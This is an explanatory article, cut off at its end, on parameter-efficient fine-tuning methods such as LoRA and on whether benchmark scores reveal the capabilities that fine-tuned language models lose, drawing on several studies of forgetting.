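# Do benchmark scores detect capability loss after parameter-efficient fine-tuning?

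## What does parameter-efficient fine-tuning freeze, and what can still change?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods adapt a large language model to a new task by training only a small set of numbers. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers stored mostly in large rectangular grids called matrices. Text enters the network as lists of numbers called vectors. Each layer multiplies those vectors by its matrices and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Unlike the weights, activations change with every prompt.

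In pretraining, developers start with random weights, run a vast body of text through the network, and adjust every weight a little at a time so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the leading models at more than a trillion weights and their training text at tens of trillions of tokens. A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning is further training, on requests paired with good responses, that makes the model usable as an assistant. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training on a smaller and usually narrower dataset, such as medical questions. The starting model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, whether only pretrained or already instruction-tuned. The target task is the task the developer wants the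 model to do better.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the update has as many entries as the model has weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a hundred fully fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take up about 35 terabytes. A hundred versions adapted with LoRA would take up about 354 gigabytes, nearly all of it for a single shared copy of the original model.

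PEFT methods split a model's parameters into a frozen set and a trained set. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for these methods, notes that the trained set can be newly added or can be a subset of the original weights. The original weights all stay unchanged only when the trained parameters are newly added. Researchers have not settled on one way to classify these methods. *PEFT-Bench* (2025) divides them into additive, reparametrized and selective methods, while *DP-SelFT* (2026) separates methods that constrain the form of an update from methods that constrain its location.

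### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the leading PEFT method. It leaves a weight matrix *W*₀ frozen and adds a trainable correction to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *A* and *B* are thin matrices. If *W*₀ turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into another vector of that length, *A* compresses the same input into *r* numbers, and *B* then expands them back to 4,096. The network scales the result by α/*r*, where α is a constant the developer picks, and adds it to *W*₀'s output. The number *r*, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can change. Hu and colleagues start *A* at random values and *B* at zero, so the correction is zero and the model is unchanged when training begins.

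*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of parameters LoRA trains for a matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output dimensions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trained parameters, about 0.4% as many as the 16,777,216 entries in the matrix itself.

Training a small number of parameters can still change the model a lot, because the two thin matrices can hold large values and the scale in front multiplies them. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on models of 400 million parameters and divided α by the square root of the rank instead of the rank. With α at 64 and a rank of 16, their multiplier is 16, while the original formula would give 4 for the same number of trained parameters.

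Developers also choose which matrices get a correction. Hu and colleagues adapted only the matrices of the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that moves information between positions in the text. Thinking Machines got far better results with LoRA when it adapted every matrix, including those of the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately.

Some variants of LoRA freeze only part of the original matrix. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compares six PEFT methods. Two of them, PiSSA and MiLoRA, begin by moving part of *W*₀ into the trainable factors and freezing the remainder. PiSSA moves the components along which the matrix acts most strongly, while MiLoRA moves the weakest ones. The model as a whole starts out unchanged, but training can now change part of the original weights.

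### The other families

Bottleneck adapters are small extra layers inside the network. In the design from *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019), each adapter shrinks an activation vector of *d* numbers to *m* numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to *d* numbers and adds it to the original vector. Each adapter has 2*md* + *d* + *m* parameters. Its matrices start near zero, so it initially passes its input through almost unchanged. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, models with these adapters scored 80.0 on average, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning of the same model, and needed only 3.6% as many trained parameters per task. These scores cover only the tasks the adapters were trained for, so they don't show whether the model's other capabilities changed.

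Prefix tuning and prompt tuning freeze all of the network's weights and train vectors that are placed before the text. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) prepends trained vectors at every layer. Every later position can attend to these vectors as if they were earlier words, so all the activations to their right depend on them. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) trains vectors at the input only. For an 11-billion-parameter model, a prompt of five such vectors contains 20,480 numbers.

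Activation scaling does even less at each point where it is applied, since it only rescales existing activations. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduces IA³, which learns one multiplier for each entry of the key and value vectors in attention and of the inner activation vectors in the feed-forward blocks. All multipliers start at 1, which leaves the activations unchanged. During training, a multiplier can move toward 0 to suppress its entry or rise above 1 to amplify it.

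Orthogonal fine-tuning multiplies the pretrained weight matrix *W*₀ by a trained matrix, whereas LoRA adds a trained update to it. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed the method for image generators in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*, and others have since applied it to language models. The adapted matrix is *W* = *RW*₀, where *R* is a rotation that starts as the identity matrix, so *W* initially equals *W*₀. Each column of *W*₀ can be treated as the weight vector of one neuron. *R* rotates all of these vectors together, which preserves the angle between any two of them. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that these angles encode much of what the network has learned. They build *R* from small blocks along the diagonal to limit the number of trained parameters.

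*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists trainable parameter counts for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.61 billion weights. LoRA at rank 8 trains 20.19 million parameters, orthogonal fine-tuning with blocks of size 32 trains 17.55 million, and IA³ trains 1.82 million.

The remaining approach trains part of the original network and adds no new parameters. Hu and colleagues include two such baselines. One updates only the last two layers, and the other, BitFit, updates only the biases, which are the constants a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. Houlsby and colleagues let the number of trained top layers vary by task, and the best settings trained 52.9% of the network on average, which is parameter-efficient only in a loose sense. These methods overwrite original values, so restoring the original network requires a saved copy.

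Researchers also combine these families in practice. Houlsby and colleagues train the normalization steps and the final classifier along with their adapters. Alderete and colleagues train a new classification layer in full even in their LoRA runs. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes an option for fully training chosen layers, such as the output layer, alongside an adapter. Readers therefore can't assume from the label "LoRA" alone that every original weight stayed frozen.

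### Merging an adapter and switching it off

From here on, "adapter" means any small trained component added to a frozen model, including LoRA updates. Someone who runs an adapted model can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the model's weights.

Merging, or folding the adapter into the weights, works for LoRA because *W*₀ and *BA* have the same shape. One computes the sum once, stores it, and runs the model at its original speed. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting *BA* recovers *W*₀, though this requires a copy of the adapter. Hugging Face's *LoRA* describes one function that merges the adapter and drops it from memory, and another that keeps a copy so that the user can reverse the merge. IA³ can also be merged, since scaling a matrix's output is the same as scaling the matrix. A bottleneck adapter can't be, because it has a nonlinear function between its two halves.

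Merging leaves the model's behaviour as it was, apart from rounding. It changes only how easily someone can undo the fine-tuning.

A separate adapter can be switched off, which Hugging Face's library does with one command. The model then runs on its base weights alone. For plain LoRA, this is exactly the starting model. For PiSSA and MiLoRA, the formula implies that removing the trained factors leaves only the remainder of *W*₀, so the missing part must be added back to recover the starting model. Switching the adapter off is useful for testing, because the same questions can be given to the model with and without it. But it also removes the new behaviour, so a user who wants the target task has the adapter on.

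### A frozen matrix and a changed answer

Freezing a model's base weights does not guarantee that it keeps its abilities. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* states, "The base weights are frozen, so the model retains its general capabilities," but a network with a single two-by-two matrix is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

Suppose the network scores two answers and chooses the one with the higher score. Let *W*₀ be the identity matrix, so that the scores equal the input. The input (1, 0) is an old question whose correct answer is the first one, and (0, 1) is an old question whose correct answer is the second. The network gets both right.

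Now add a LoRA update of rank one, with a scale of 1. It consists of a column *b* = (0, 1.5) times a row *a* = (1, 0):

*W* = *W*₀ + *ba*ᵀ = [1 0; 0 1] + [0 0; 1.5 0] = [1 0; 1.5 1]

(The semicolons separate rows.) Every entry of *W*₀ is unchanged, but the input (1, 0) now produces the scores (1, 1.5), so the model picks the second answer. A question that changes from right to wrong in this way, or from wrong to right, is called a flip. The input (0, 1) still produces (0, 1).

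This happens because, for any input *x*, the update adds *b* multiplied by the dot product of *a* and *x* to the output. The dot product is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 1 for (1, 0), so the update adds all of *b*, and 0 for (0, 1), so it adds nothing. The vector *a* therefore determines which inputs the update affects, and *b* determines the direction in which their outputs change.

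Whether an affected answer flips also depends on its margin. With a weaker update, *b* = (0, 0.5), the input (1, 0) gives scores of (1, 0.5), so the first answer still wins, but its lead falls from 1 to 0.5. The input (1, 0.6) has the same overlap with *a* but starts with a lead of only 0.4. Its scores go from (1, 0.6) to (1, 1.1), so the answer flips.

Thinking Machines describes a LoRA update *BA* of rank *r* as a sum of *r* products, each of one column and one row. A rank-8 update to a matrix with 4,096 inputs therefore responds to at most eight input directions, and it has no effect on inputs in the remaining space of at least 4,088 dimensions. But ordinary training rewards only success on the target task, so it doesn't steer those eight directions away from the ones that old inputs use. If old and new inputs are both English sentences, some overlap is likely. A frozen layer above an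 adapted one also receives altered activations, even though its own weights haven't changed.

Interference therefore depends on how much old inputs overlap with the directions the adapter responds to, how large the change is, and how far the old answer led the alternatives. It does not depend on the share of weights that are frozen.

The same is true of methods that preserve more structure. Orthogonal fine-tuning preserves the angles between columns, so rotating the two-by-two identity matrix by 60 degrees leaves its columns 90 degrees apart. But if the rotation is counterclockwise, the input (1, 0) becomes roughly (0.5, 0.87), and the second answer again has the higher score.

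### How benchmarks turn answers into scores

Developers usually run benchmarks to check whether a model's old answers have changed. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with reference answers and a scoring rule, and the score is most often the percentage of questions answered correctly. The two common ways to determine a language model's answer can give different results for the same model.

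The first method compares the probabilities of the offered options. For example, the question "What is the capital of Australia?" might have the options Sydney, Canberra and Perth. The test software appends each option to the question in turn and computes how probable the model makes it, without asking the model to write anything. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), the option with the highest log-probability counts as the model's answer. If an option has several tokens, the software adds up their log-probabilities, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it.

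Details of this rule can change which option wins. Longer options tend to lose because each added token multiplies the probability by at most 1. For example, an option of two tokens with probability 0.5 each has a total probability of 0.25, so it loses to a single-token option with probability 0.3. Liu and colleagues, among others, correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, which makes the two-token option win. Evaluators can also compare either the full text of the options or only the letters A, B and C in front of them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that predicting the letter is far simpler. The software in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) also computes each option's probability without the question, which makes it possible to discount options that are merely common phrases.

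In the second method, the model writes a reply, and a program extracts the answer and compares it with the reference. If the model samples among several likely tokens instead of always choosing the most probable one, the answer can vary between runs. This method is closer to what a user sees, but it also tests whether the model follows the expected format. According to the textbook, a reply that doesn't follow the format counts as incorrect. An adapter trained on one-word labels or computer code could change the format of replies to unrelated questions, which would lower the score even when the replies contain the right fact.

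Evaluators more commonly compare probabilities for models that have only gone through pretraining, while matching a written answer is standard after instruction tuning. Closed models do not expose the necessary probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, ranks options by probability for models with public weights and uses generated text for closed ones. Comparing probabilities also takes less computation. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that scoring an option takes one pass through the network, while writing an answer takes one pass per token.

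Comparing the probabilities of answer options made sense for early models, whose free text was often impossible to interpret, as *Look at the Text* (2024) recounts. The practice has become doubtful for instruction-tuned models. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability with the answer the model went on to write, and found that the first often misrepresents the second. The study tested released chat models without adapters, but it shows that a model's measured answer depends partly on the scoring method. A model can therefore be compared before and after fine-tuning only if the same scoring method is used both times.

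### Capability, retention and two kinds of loss

A capability is something a model can do across a range of cases, such as adding fractions or translating from French, given a suitable prompt. A benchmark score is evidence about a capability, gathered with one prompt format and one scoring rule.

Retention is how well the fine-tuned model still does what the starting model could do outside the target task. Huang and colleagues measure it for both full fine-tuning and PEFT as the average score on three general benchmarks, and most of the methods they tested lowered that score. Li and colleagues, who study only PEFT methods, measure it in their language models by how much less probability the fine-tuned model assigns to ordinary encyclopedia text, without using any questions. Forgetting is a measured fall in retention, whatever the cause.

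Such a fall can occur because a capability has been erased, meaning the fine-tuned model no longer contains the underlying information, or because it has become inaccessible, meaning the model still stores it but does not show it under ordinary prompts. The two-by-two network can illustrate both cases if we compare the earlier update with one that has the same *a* but uses *b* = (−1, 1).

| Network | Scores for (1, 0) | Scores for (0, 1) |
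|---|---|---|
| *W*₀ alone | (1, 0): first answer, right | (0, 1): second answer, right |
| With *b* = (0, 1.5) | (1, 1.5): second answer, wrong | (0, 1): second answer, right |
| With *b* = (−1, 1) | (0, 1): second answer, wrong | (0, 1): second answer, right |

Both updates cut accuracy from two out of two to one out of two, with the error on the same question. After the first update, subtracting 1.5 times the first score from the second recovers the old answers, so the scores still distinguish the two inputs and only the way of reading them is wrong. After the second update, both inputs produce identical scores, so no later step can tell them apart. The running network has lost that information, even though the sum still contains a frozen copy of *W*₀.

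A score can therefore fail to show a loss (a miss), or fall while the capability is still stored (a false alarm), as it does after the first update in the table. Both networks have the same accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

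## How much do models lose, and does freezing most weights reduce the loss?

The claim that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning is widespread largely because of one set of experiments on Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model with about 7 billion weights. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the model on programming and on mathematics, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The LoRA runs adapted every matrix in the attention and feed-forward blocks.

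The experiments used two kinds of training. In continued pretraining, the model trained on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code or mathematical web pages. In instruction tuning, it trained on 73 million tokens of programming exercises or 103 million tokens of mathematical word problems, for up to 16 epochs (passes through the data).

The target-task tests were HumanEval, in which the model writes Python functions that must pass a set of checks, and GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems. Retention was average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene in HellaSwag, identifies what an ambiguous pronoun refers to in WinoGrande, and answers school science questions in ARC-Challenge. The software scored these three by comparing the probabilities of the options, so the models never had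 to write an answer.

The table gives scores in percent for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at rank 256. The last two rows pair runs of different lengths that reached similar target scores.

| Training data | Full: target | Full: retention | LoRA: target | LoRA: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | 26.3 | 54.5 | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| Mathematical web pages, 20 billion tokens | 29.3 | 61.8 | 20.2 | 61.6 |
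| Programming exercises (full 8 epochs, LoRA 4) | 49.7 | 44.6 | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| Word problems (full 2 epochs, LoRA 4) | 64.1 | 59.9 | 62.5 | 59.9 |

On code, LoRA preserved old abilities clearly better than full fine-tuning. After training on the programming exercises, both methods reached about 50% on HumanEval, but the fully fine-tuned model scored 18.5 points lower on the retention tests. On mathematics, the two methods retained nearly the same amount, and full fine-tuning learned more, by 9 points when trained on the web pages.

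Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will trivially forget less, so the useful comparison is between models that have learned the same amount. They read their results as showing that LoRA can offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, and full fine-tuning the better one for mathematics. They note that the mathematical web pages, which caused the least forgetting, consist largely of ordinary English sentences.

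LoRA models could still lose a lot, even though every original weight stayed frozen. At rank 256, retention fell from 65.5% after one epoch of programming exercises to 51.7% after sixteen. Full fine-tuning ended at 41.4% and rank 16 at 60.9%. But rank 16 had learned much less, scoring 35.8% on HumanEval after four epochs, compared with 49.8% for rank 256.

Retention also depended on the training data. On a broad mixture of conversations, science, mathematics and code, the fully fine-tuned model had the best retention after two epochs, at 66.0%, compared with about 65% for the LoRA models. By the sixth epoch, its retention had fallen to 62.1%, below that of every LoRA model.

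Two further checks on the programming exercises favoured LoRA. Full fine-tuning caused about as much forgetting with weight decay or attention dropout, two standard regularisation methods, as without them. When each model generated 50 solutions per HumanEval problem, the fully fine-tuned model produced fewer distinct solutions than the starting model, and the LoRA model fell in between.

### Which PEFT methods lose least?

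Biderman and colleagues tested one PEFT method on one model. *PEFT-Arena*, the 2026 benchmark by Huang and colleagues that supplied the parameter counts in the previous section, covers ten PEFT methods and full fine-tuning on two models. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was smaller and already instruction-tuned. Huang and colleagues trained each for four epochs on either 50,000 mathematics problems or 23,000 medical questions.

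The target score for mathematics averages results on three sets of competition-style problems. The general score, which measures retention, averages results on IFEval (following explicit instructions), Natural Questions (factual questions) and BBH (varied reasoning puzzles). Models write out their answers in these tests, unlike in the ones Biderman and colleagues used.

The table shows the mathematics runs, in percent, and includes two new methods. KeepLoRA is a LoRA variant that steers updates away from the directions in which the original matrix acts most strongly. VeRA freezes even LoRA's thin matrices at random values and trains only small vectors that rescale them.

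| Method | Qwen: target | Qwen: general | Llama: target | Llama: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.3 | 47.0 | 27.8 | 53.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.6 | 34.2 | 33.9 | 39.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 24.1 | 36.6 |
| Orthogonal, block 32 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 30.6 | 40.7 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | 40.5 | 43.8 | 15.2 | 40.7 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 44.5 | 24.8 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| VeRA | 39.4 | 47.3 | 28.8 | 46.8 |
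| IA³ | 35.1 | 44.7 | 29.7 | 45.7 |

On Qwen, full fine-tuning gained 15.3 points on the target and lost 12.7 on the general tests, or 0.8 points lost per point gained. LoRA at rank 8 gained 7.2 and lost 7.8, or 1.1 points lost per point gained, so it lost less in total but more relative to its gain. Orthogonal fine-tuning gained 11.6 and lost 2.6, or 0.2 points lost per point gained.

Freezing the original weights did not always reduce the loss in the Llama results. After mathematics training, LoRA at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 lost between 15.5 and 17.2 points in general capability, while full fine-tuning lost 13.2. All four LoRA models also became worse at mathematics. After medical training, full fine-tuning lost 27.0 points and LoRA lost 21.2 to 25.0.

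Methods that keep the general score high often do so by changing the model very little. After medical training on Qwen, VeRA and IA³ left the general score unchanged or slightly higher, but their medical scores fell by 17.9 and 16.3 points. By contrast, PiSSA, which trains the strongest components of the original matrices, nearly destroyed the Llama model. The number of trained parameters doesn't reliably predict the damage, since PiSSA trains exactly as many as LoRA at the same rank.

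On Qwen mathematics, LoRA's general loss rose from 5.3 points at rank 4 to 7.8 at rank 8 and 12.1 at rank 16, then fell to 8.8 at rank 32. Huang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the drop at rank 32 could be due to randomness in training.

All of these runs were supervised, meaning the model learned to reproduce given answers. The benchmark also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The general losses nearly vanished in that setting. On Qwen mathematics, full fine-tuning gained 12.3 target points, orthogonal fine-tuning 12.6 and LoRA 11.6, and all three also gained between 1.3 and 1.9 general points. In medicine, however, LoRA lost 4.2 general points and full fine-tuning lost 3.8, while their target scores hardly changed.

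Huang and colleagues link the milder losses to the model training on its own answers, which keeps it close to what it already does. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because the reinforcement-learning runs also used a lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It was 50 times lower for full fine-tuning and 20 times lower for the PEFT methods. The reinforcement-learning runs also lasted only 200 steps, while the batch size and epoch count imply about 780 for the supervised mathematics runs.

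### A tuned comparison with a different ranking

Orthogonal fine-tuning did much worse in the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, which tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 mathematics or coding examples with six PEFT methods: LoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA, orthogonal fine-tuning, DoRA (which trains the lengths and directions of weight vectors separately) and HRA (which multiplies the weight matrix by a series of trained reflections). They also trained an image generator to draw a particular cat. For each method and size, they tried at least five learning rates, kept the one that did best on held-out examples of the target task, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

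For the language models, they measured forgetting as the rise in the average negative log-probability of the next token on 200 encyclopedia documents. After coding training on Llama, the rise was 0.011 for LoRA, 0.025 for orthogonal fine-tuning and 0.043 for PiSSA. This means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 1.1%, 2.5% and 4.2%, respectively.

LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings: four of the six in mathematics, both in coding and three of the four with images. Its average rank among the six methods was 1.58, where 1 means the least forgetting, while orthogonal fine-tuning averaged 4.58. When Li and colleagues chose the learning rate using two seeds and measured forgetting on the third, LoRA still caused the least forgetting in 8 of 12 settings. In *PEFT-Arena*, by contrast, orthogonal fine-tuning had the best balance and LoRA was mediocre.

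Learning rates probably explain part of the conflict. Huang and colleagues used a rate of 0.0002 for every PEFT method. In the tuned comparison on Qwen mathematics, the best rates for orthogonal fine-tuning were between 0.0001 and 0.0003, while LoRA's were 0.00001 at rank 14 and 0.00003 at rank 28. A shared rate of 0.0002 may therefore have been much too high for LoRA. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies differ in data and batch size, and LoRA's best rate on Llama was 0.0003 at every rank.

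In one exception among the tuned results, the selection procedure picked a learning rate of 0.001 for LoRA at rank 7 on Qwen, a hundred times the rate it picked at rank 14. Accuracy on the GSM8K test was almost the same (83.1% and 83.2%), but LoRA forgot about twelve times as much at rank 7. At this size, which is close to the one in the *PEFT-Arena* table, LoRA forgot the most of all six methods, and orthogonal fine-tuning forgot less than half as much. So the two studies agree where LoRA's learning rate was high.

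Differences between seeds are a weaker explanation, because forgetting in the tuned language runs varied much less between seeds than between methods. On Llama coding, for instance, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.0006 for LoRA and 0.0025 for orthogonal fine-tuning, while the gap between the two methods was 0.014. Scores on written answers could vary more, however, and *PEFT-Arena* has no repeated runs that would show by how much.

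The retention measures also differ. The probability of encyclopedia text measures whether the model still predicts ordinary prose, while the general score in *PEFT-Arena* depends on following instructions and giving a final answer in the expected form. Its supervised training allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, but the general tests used a context length of 1,024. A model that had learned to write long worked solutions might reach that limit before it answered, which would lower its score even if it had lost no knowledge. The amount of training differed too, with four epochs over 50,000 problems in one study and one epoch over 20,000 in the other.

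The rankings in the wider literature are supported by weaker evidence than either study provides. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduce PEFT methods and compare them with a trained baseline. Only nine document training both methods repeatedly and measuring the spread between runs. Seven document choosing a learning rate separately for each method, from at least three candidates and by a stated validation criterion. Three of those seven chose it using the same data on which they reported results, or data they did not name. No comparison met all four of the review's criteria, which also require stating the candidate rates and matching the experimental conditions. Most of the remaining cases are unclear, so some researchers may have taken precautions they did not report. The review took its papers from the list of methods in Hugging Face's library and relied partly on AI tools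 to read them.

The tuned comparison includes no full fine-tuning, so while it can rank ways of training a few parameters, it can't show whether any of them beats training all the weights.

### Is LoRA's advantage only a smaller step?

Lowering the learning rate can also reduce how much full fine-tuning changes the weights. If that protects old abilities as well as LoRA does, freezing the weights has no special benefit for retention.

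A short calculation shows why the size of the update matters so much. Let θ₀ stand for the starting model's weights, Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes and *L* for the model's average error on its pretraining text. Pretraining has already brought *L* close to a minimum, where its slope is about zero, so for a small change

*L*(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ *L*(θ₀) + ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ

where the matrix *H* describes how sharply the error curves upward in each direction. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, use this approximation to analyse forgetting. It implies that halving Δ cuts the damage to a quarter. The error on the new task still has a slope at the starting point, so halving a small update gives up only about half of the improvement there. Direction matters too, because a large change along a direction where *H* is nearly flat costs almost nothing. A method could therefore be better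 than another at the same update size, and only an experiment with many learning rates can show whether it is.

Liu and colleagues ran such an experiment on GPT-2-small, an older and much smaller language model. They pretrained it and then trained it on mathematics, coding or general instructions, using full fine-tuning and LoRA. For each method they tried a range of learning rates, saved checkpoints during training, and plotted how much each checkpoint had learned against how much it had forgotten. They measured both by prediction error on text.

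At the learning rate that was best for the target task, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, as in the 2024 experiments. But across the full range of rates, every LoRA checkpoint had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Llama-2-7B gave the same result after one epoch on the math word problems that Biderman and colleagues had used. Liu and colleagues consider the two sets of findings compatible because the earlier study kept only the rate that was best for learning in each setting.

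This weakens the claim that LoRA protects old abilities because its update is low-rank, but it doesn't overturn the strongest part of the 2024 evidence, LoRA's large advantage in code. Liu and colleagues tested code only on the small GPT-2 model. On the 7-billion-weight model, they tested mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning slightly better.

LoRA's apparent advantage may also depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns the errors on each batch of examples into changes to the weights. Liu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning had the best balance when it used the same optimizer as pretraining, which for Llama-2-7B was AdamW. The main experiments in the 2024 paper used LionW instead, because it gave better HumanEval scores with both methods. If changing the optimizer hurts full fine-tuning more than LoRA, then some of LoRA's apparent advantage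 came from that choice.

There is evidence that freezing most weights reduces the loss. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) pretrained two models of 561 million weights each, one with the optimizer Adam and one with the newer optimizer Muon, then fine-tuned each with both. Switching optimizers made the results worse, but LoRA shrank this penalty by 78% for the Adam-pretrained model and 39% for the Muon-pretrained one. The best learning rate was also lower when the optimizers differed. Qu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched optimizer disrupts what the model has learned in proportion to the strength of the update, and that LoRA helps by limiting that strength. However, they measured the penalty on the fine-tuning text, so these figures are indirect evidence about forgetting.

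LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning even after careful tuning, at least at low rank. Qu and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method on Llama-2-7B and averaged results over three seeds. With Adam, LoRA at rank 8 scored 59.6% on GSM8K and 27.9% on HumanEval, compared with 61.7% and 35.6% for full fine-tuning. Higher ranks can close the gap, as the 2024 results with rank 256 show. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) also found that plain LoRA can be highly competitive when properly configured.

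Researchers can also shrink an update after training. Huang and colleagues scaled the trained rotations in their orthogonally fine-tuned Qwen model by 0.4. The general score rose from 44.4% to 47.5%, slightly above the starting model's 47.0%, and the mathematics score rose from 46.9% to 48.1%. Training had evidently moved the model further than it needed to. They found that stopping training early did not give the same balance between the two scores, because scaling moves the model straight back toward its starting point, while training follows a different path.

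Other methods adjust the training signal. According to Huang and colleagues, one method, from *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), reduces the influence of tokens that are difficult for the model.

Whether LoRA preserves more capability than full fine-tuning depends on how the developer chooses the learning rate. A developer who looks only at the target task will tend to pick a high rate, at which LoRA usually loses less capability. If they also measure retention, they can lower the learning rate for full fine-tuning and may do as well as LoRA or better, but they need a reliable retention test and enough memory to train every weight.

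### Training on several tasks in a row

Fine-tuning a model on one task after another can make it worse at the earlier ones. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, tested this on BERT-base, an older and smaller model that classifies text instead of writing it. The four tasks were, in order, judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a film review is positive. Forgetting here means the drop in accuracy on an earlier task after the model finished training on it, so it does not include the loss of abilities from pretraining.

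Forgetting averaged 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with rank-8 LoRA over five seeds, but the fully fine-tuned models still ended with higher average accuracy (64.5% vs. 59.5%).

The LoRA models had little to forget because they had learned much less in the first place, which reconciles the two results. Forgetting could affect only three of the four tasks, so full fine-tuning must have averaged about 64.5 + ¾ × 19.9 = 79.4% just after training on each task. The same calculation gives 60.0% for LoRA. The LoRA runs may have been undertrained, because Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best with a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

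Elastic weight consolidation, which trains all the weights but penalizes changes to those that mattered most for earlier tasks, did better overall despite a much worse forgetting figure. Its best setting lost 15.5 points to forgetting but finished at 67.0%, above both LoRA and ordinary full fine-tuning, although its runs used a different set of seeds.

Pandey attributes LoRA's low forgetting to the frozen weights rather than to the low rank of the update. In a smaller experiment with three seeds, forgetting was 14.8 points with 86.5% of the weights frozen and 13.2 with 93.0% frozen. It dropped to 5.2 at 95.1% and 3.1 at 99.5%, where only the final classifier was trainable. With LoRA on all layers, forgetting was 2.6 points. Since training the classifier alone did nearly as well as LoRA, low rank is not necessary for the effect. But these runs have the same weakness as the main result, because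 a model with fewer trainable weights may also learn less to begin with.

Pandey also examined internal representations in two other models. For each task, Pandey averaged the model's activations over many inputs and compared the averages between tasks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In GPT-2, the similarity was 0.999 with all the original weights frozen and 0.894 after full fine-tuning. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the corresponding values were 0.932 and 0.638. The drop in GPT-2 was clearest in the last layer.

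These probes suggest that freezing keeps the tasks in a shared internal space. They don't establish that the shared space preserves accuracy, since a model that had barely adapted to its tasks would also represent them all alike. The frozen GPT-2 model did have the lower mean accuracy, 67.1% against 70.1%.

Low average forgetting can also hide a large loss on one task. When Pandey extended the sequence to six tasks, LoRA's average forgetting was still only 5.6 points, but accuracy on the paraphrase task had fallen by more than 35 points.

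## What happens inside the network when a capability degrades?

Retention scores show how much capability a model has lost, but not which part of the weight change caused the loss. To find that part, researchers split each weight matrix into components and compare the components before and after fine-tuning.

The standard tool for this is singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum:

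*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each component has an input direction *v*, an output direction *u* and a strength σ, called the singular value. For an input *x*, the component multiplies the dot product of *v* and *x* by σ, scales *u* by the result, and adds it to the output. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. For example, the matrix [3 0; 0 1] has one component that triples the part of an input along the first axis and another that leaves the part along the second axis unchanged. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 components. The dominant, or top, components are those with the largest singular values. Their order is unrelated to the rank of a LoRA update.

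### Intruder dimensions

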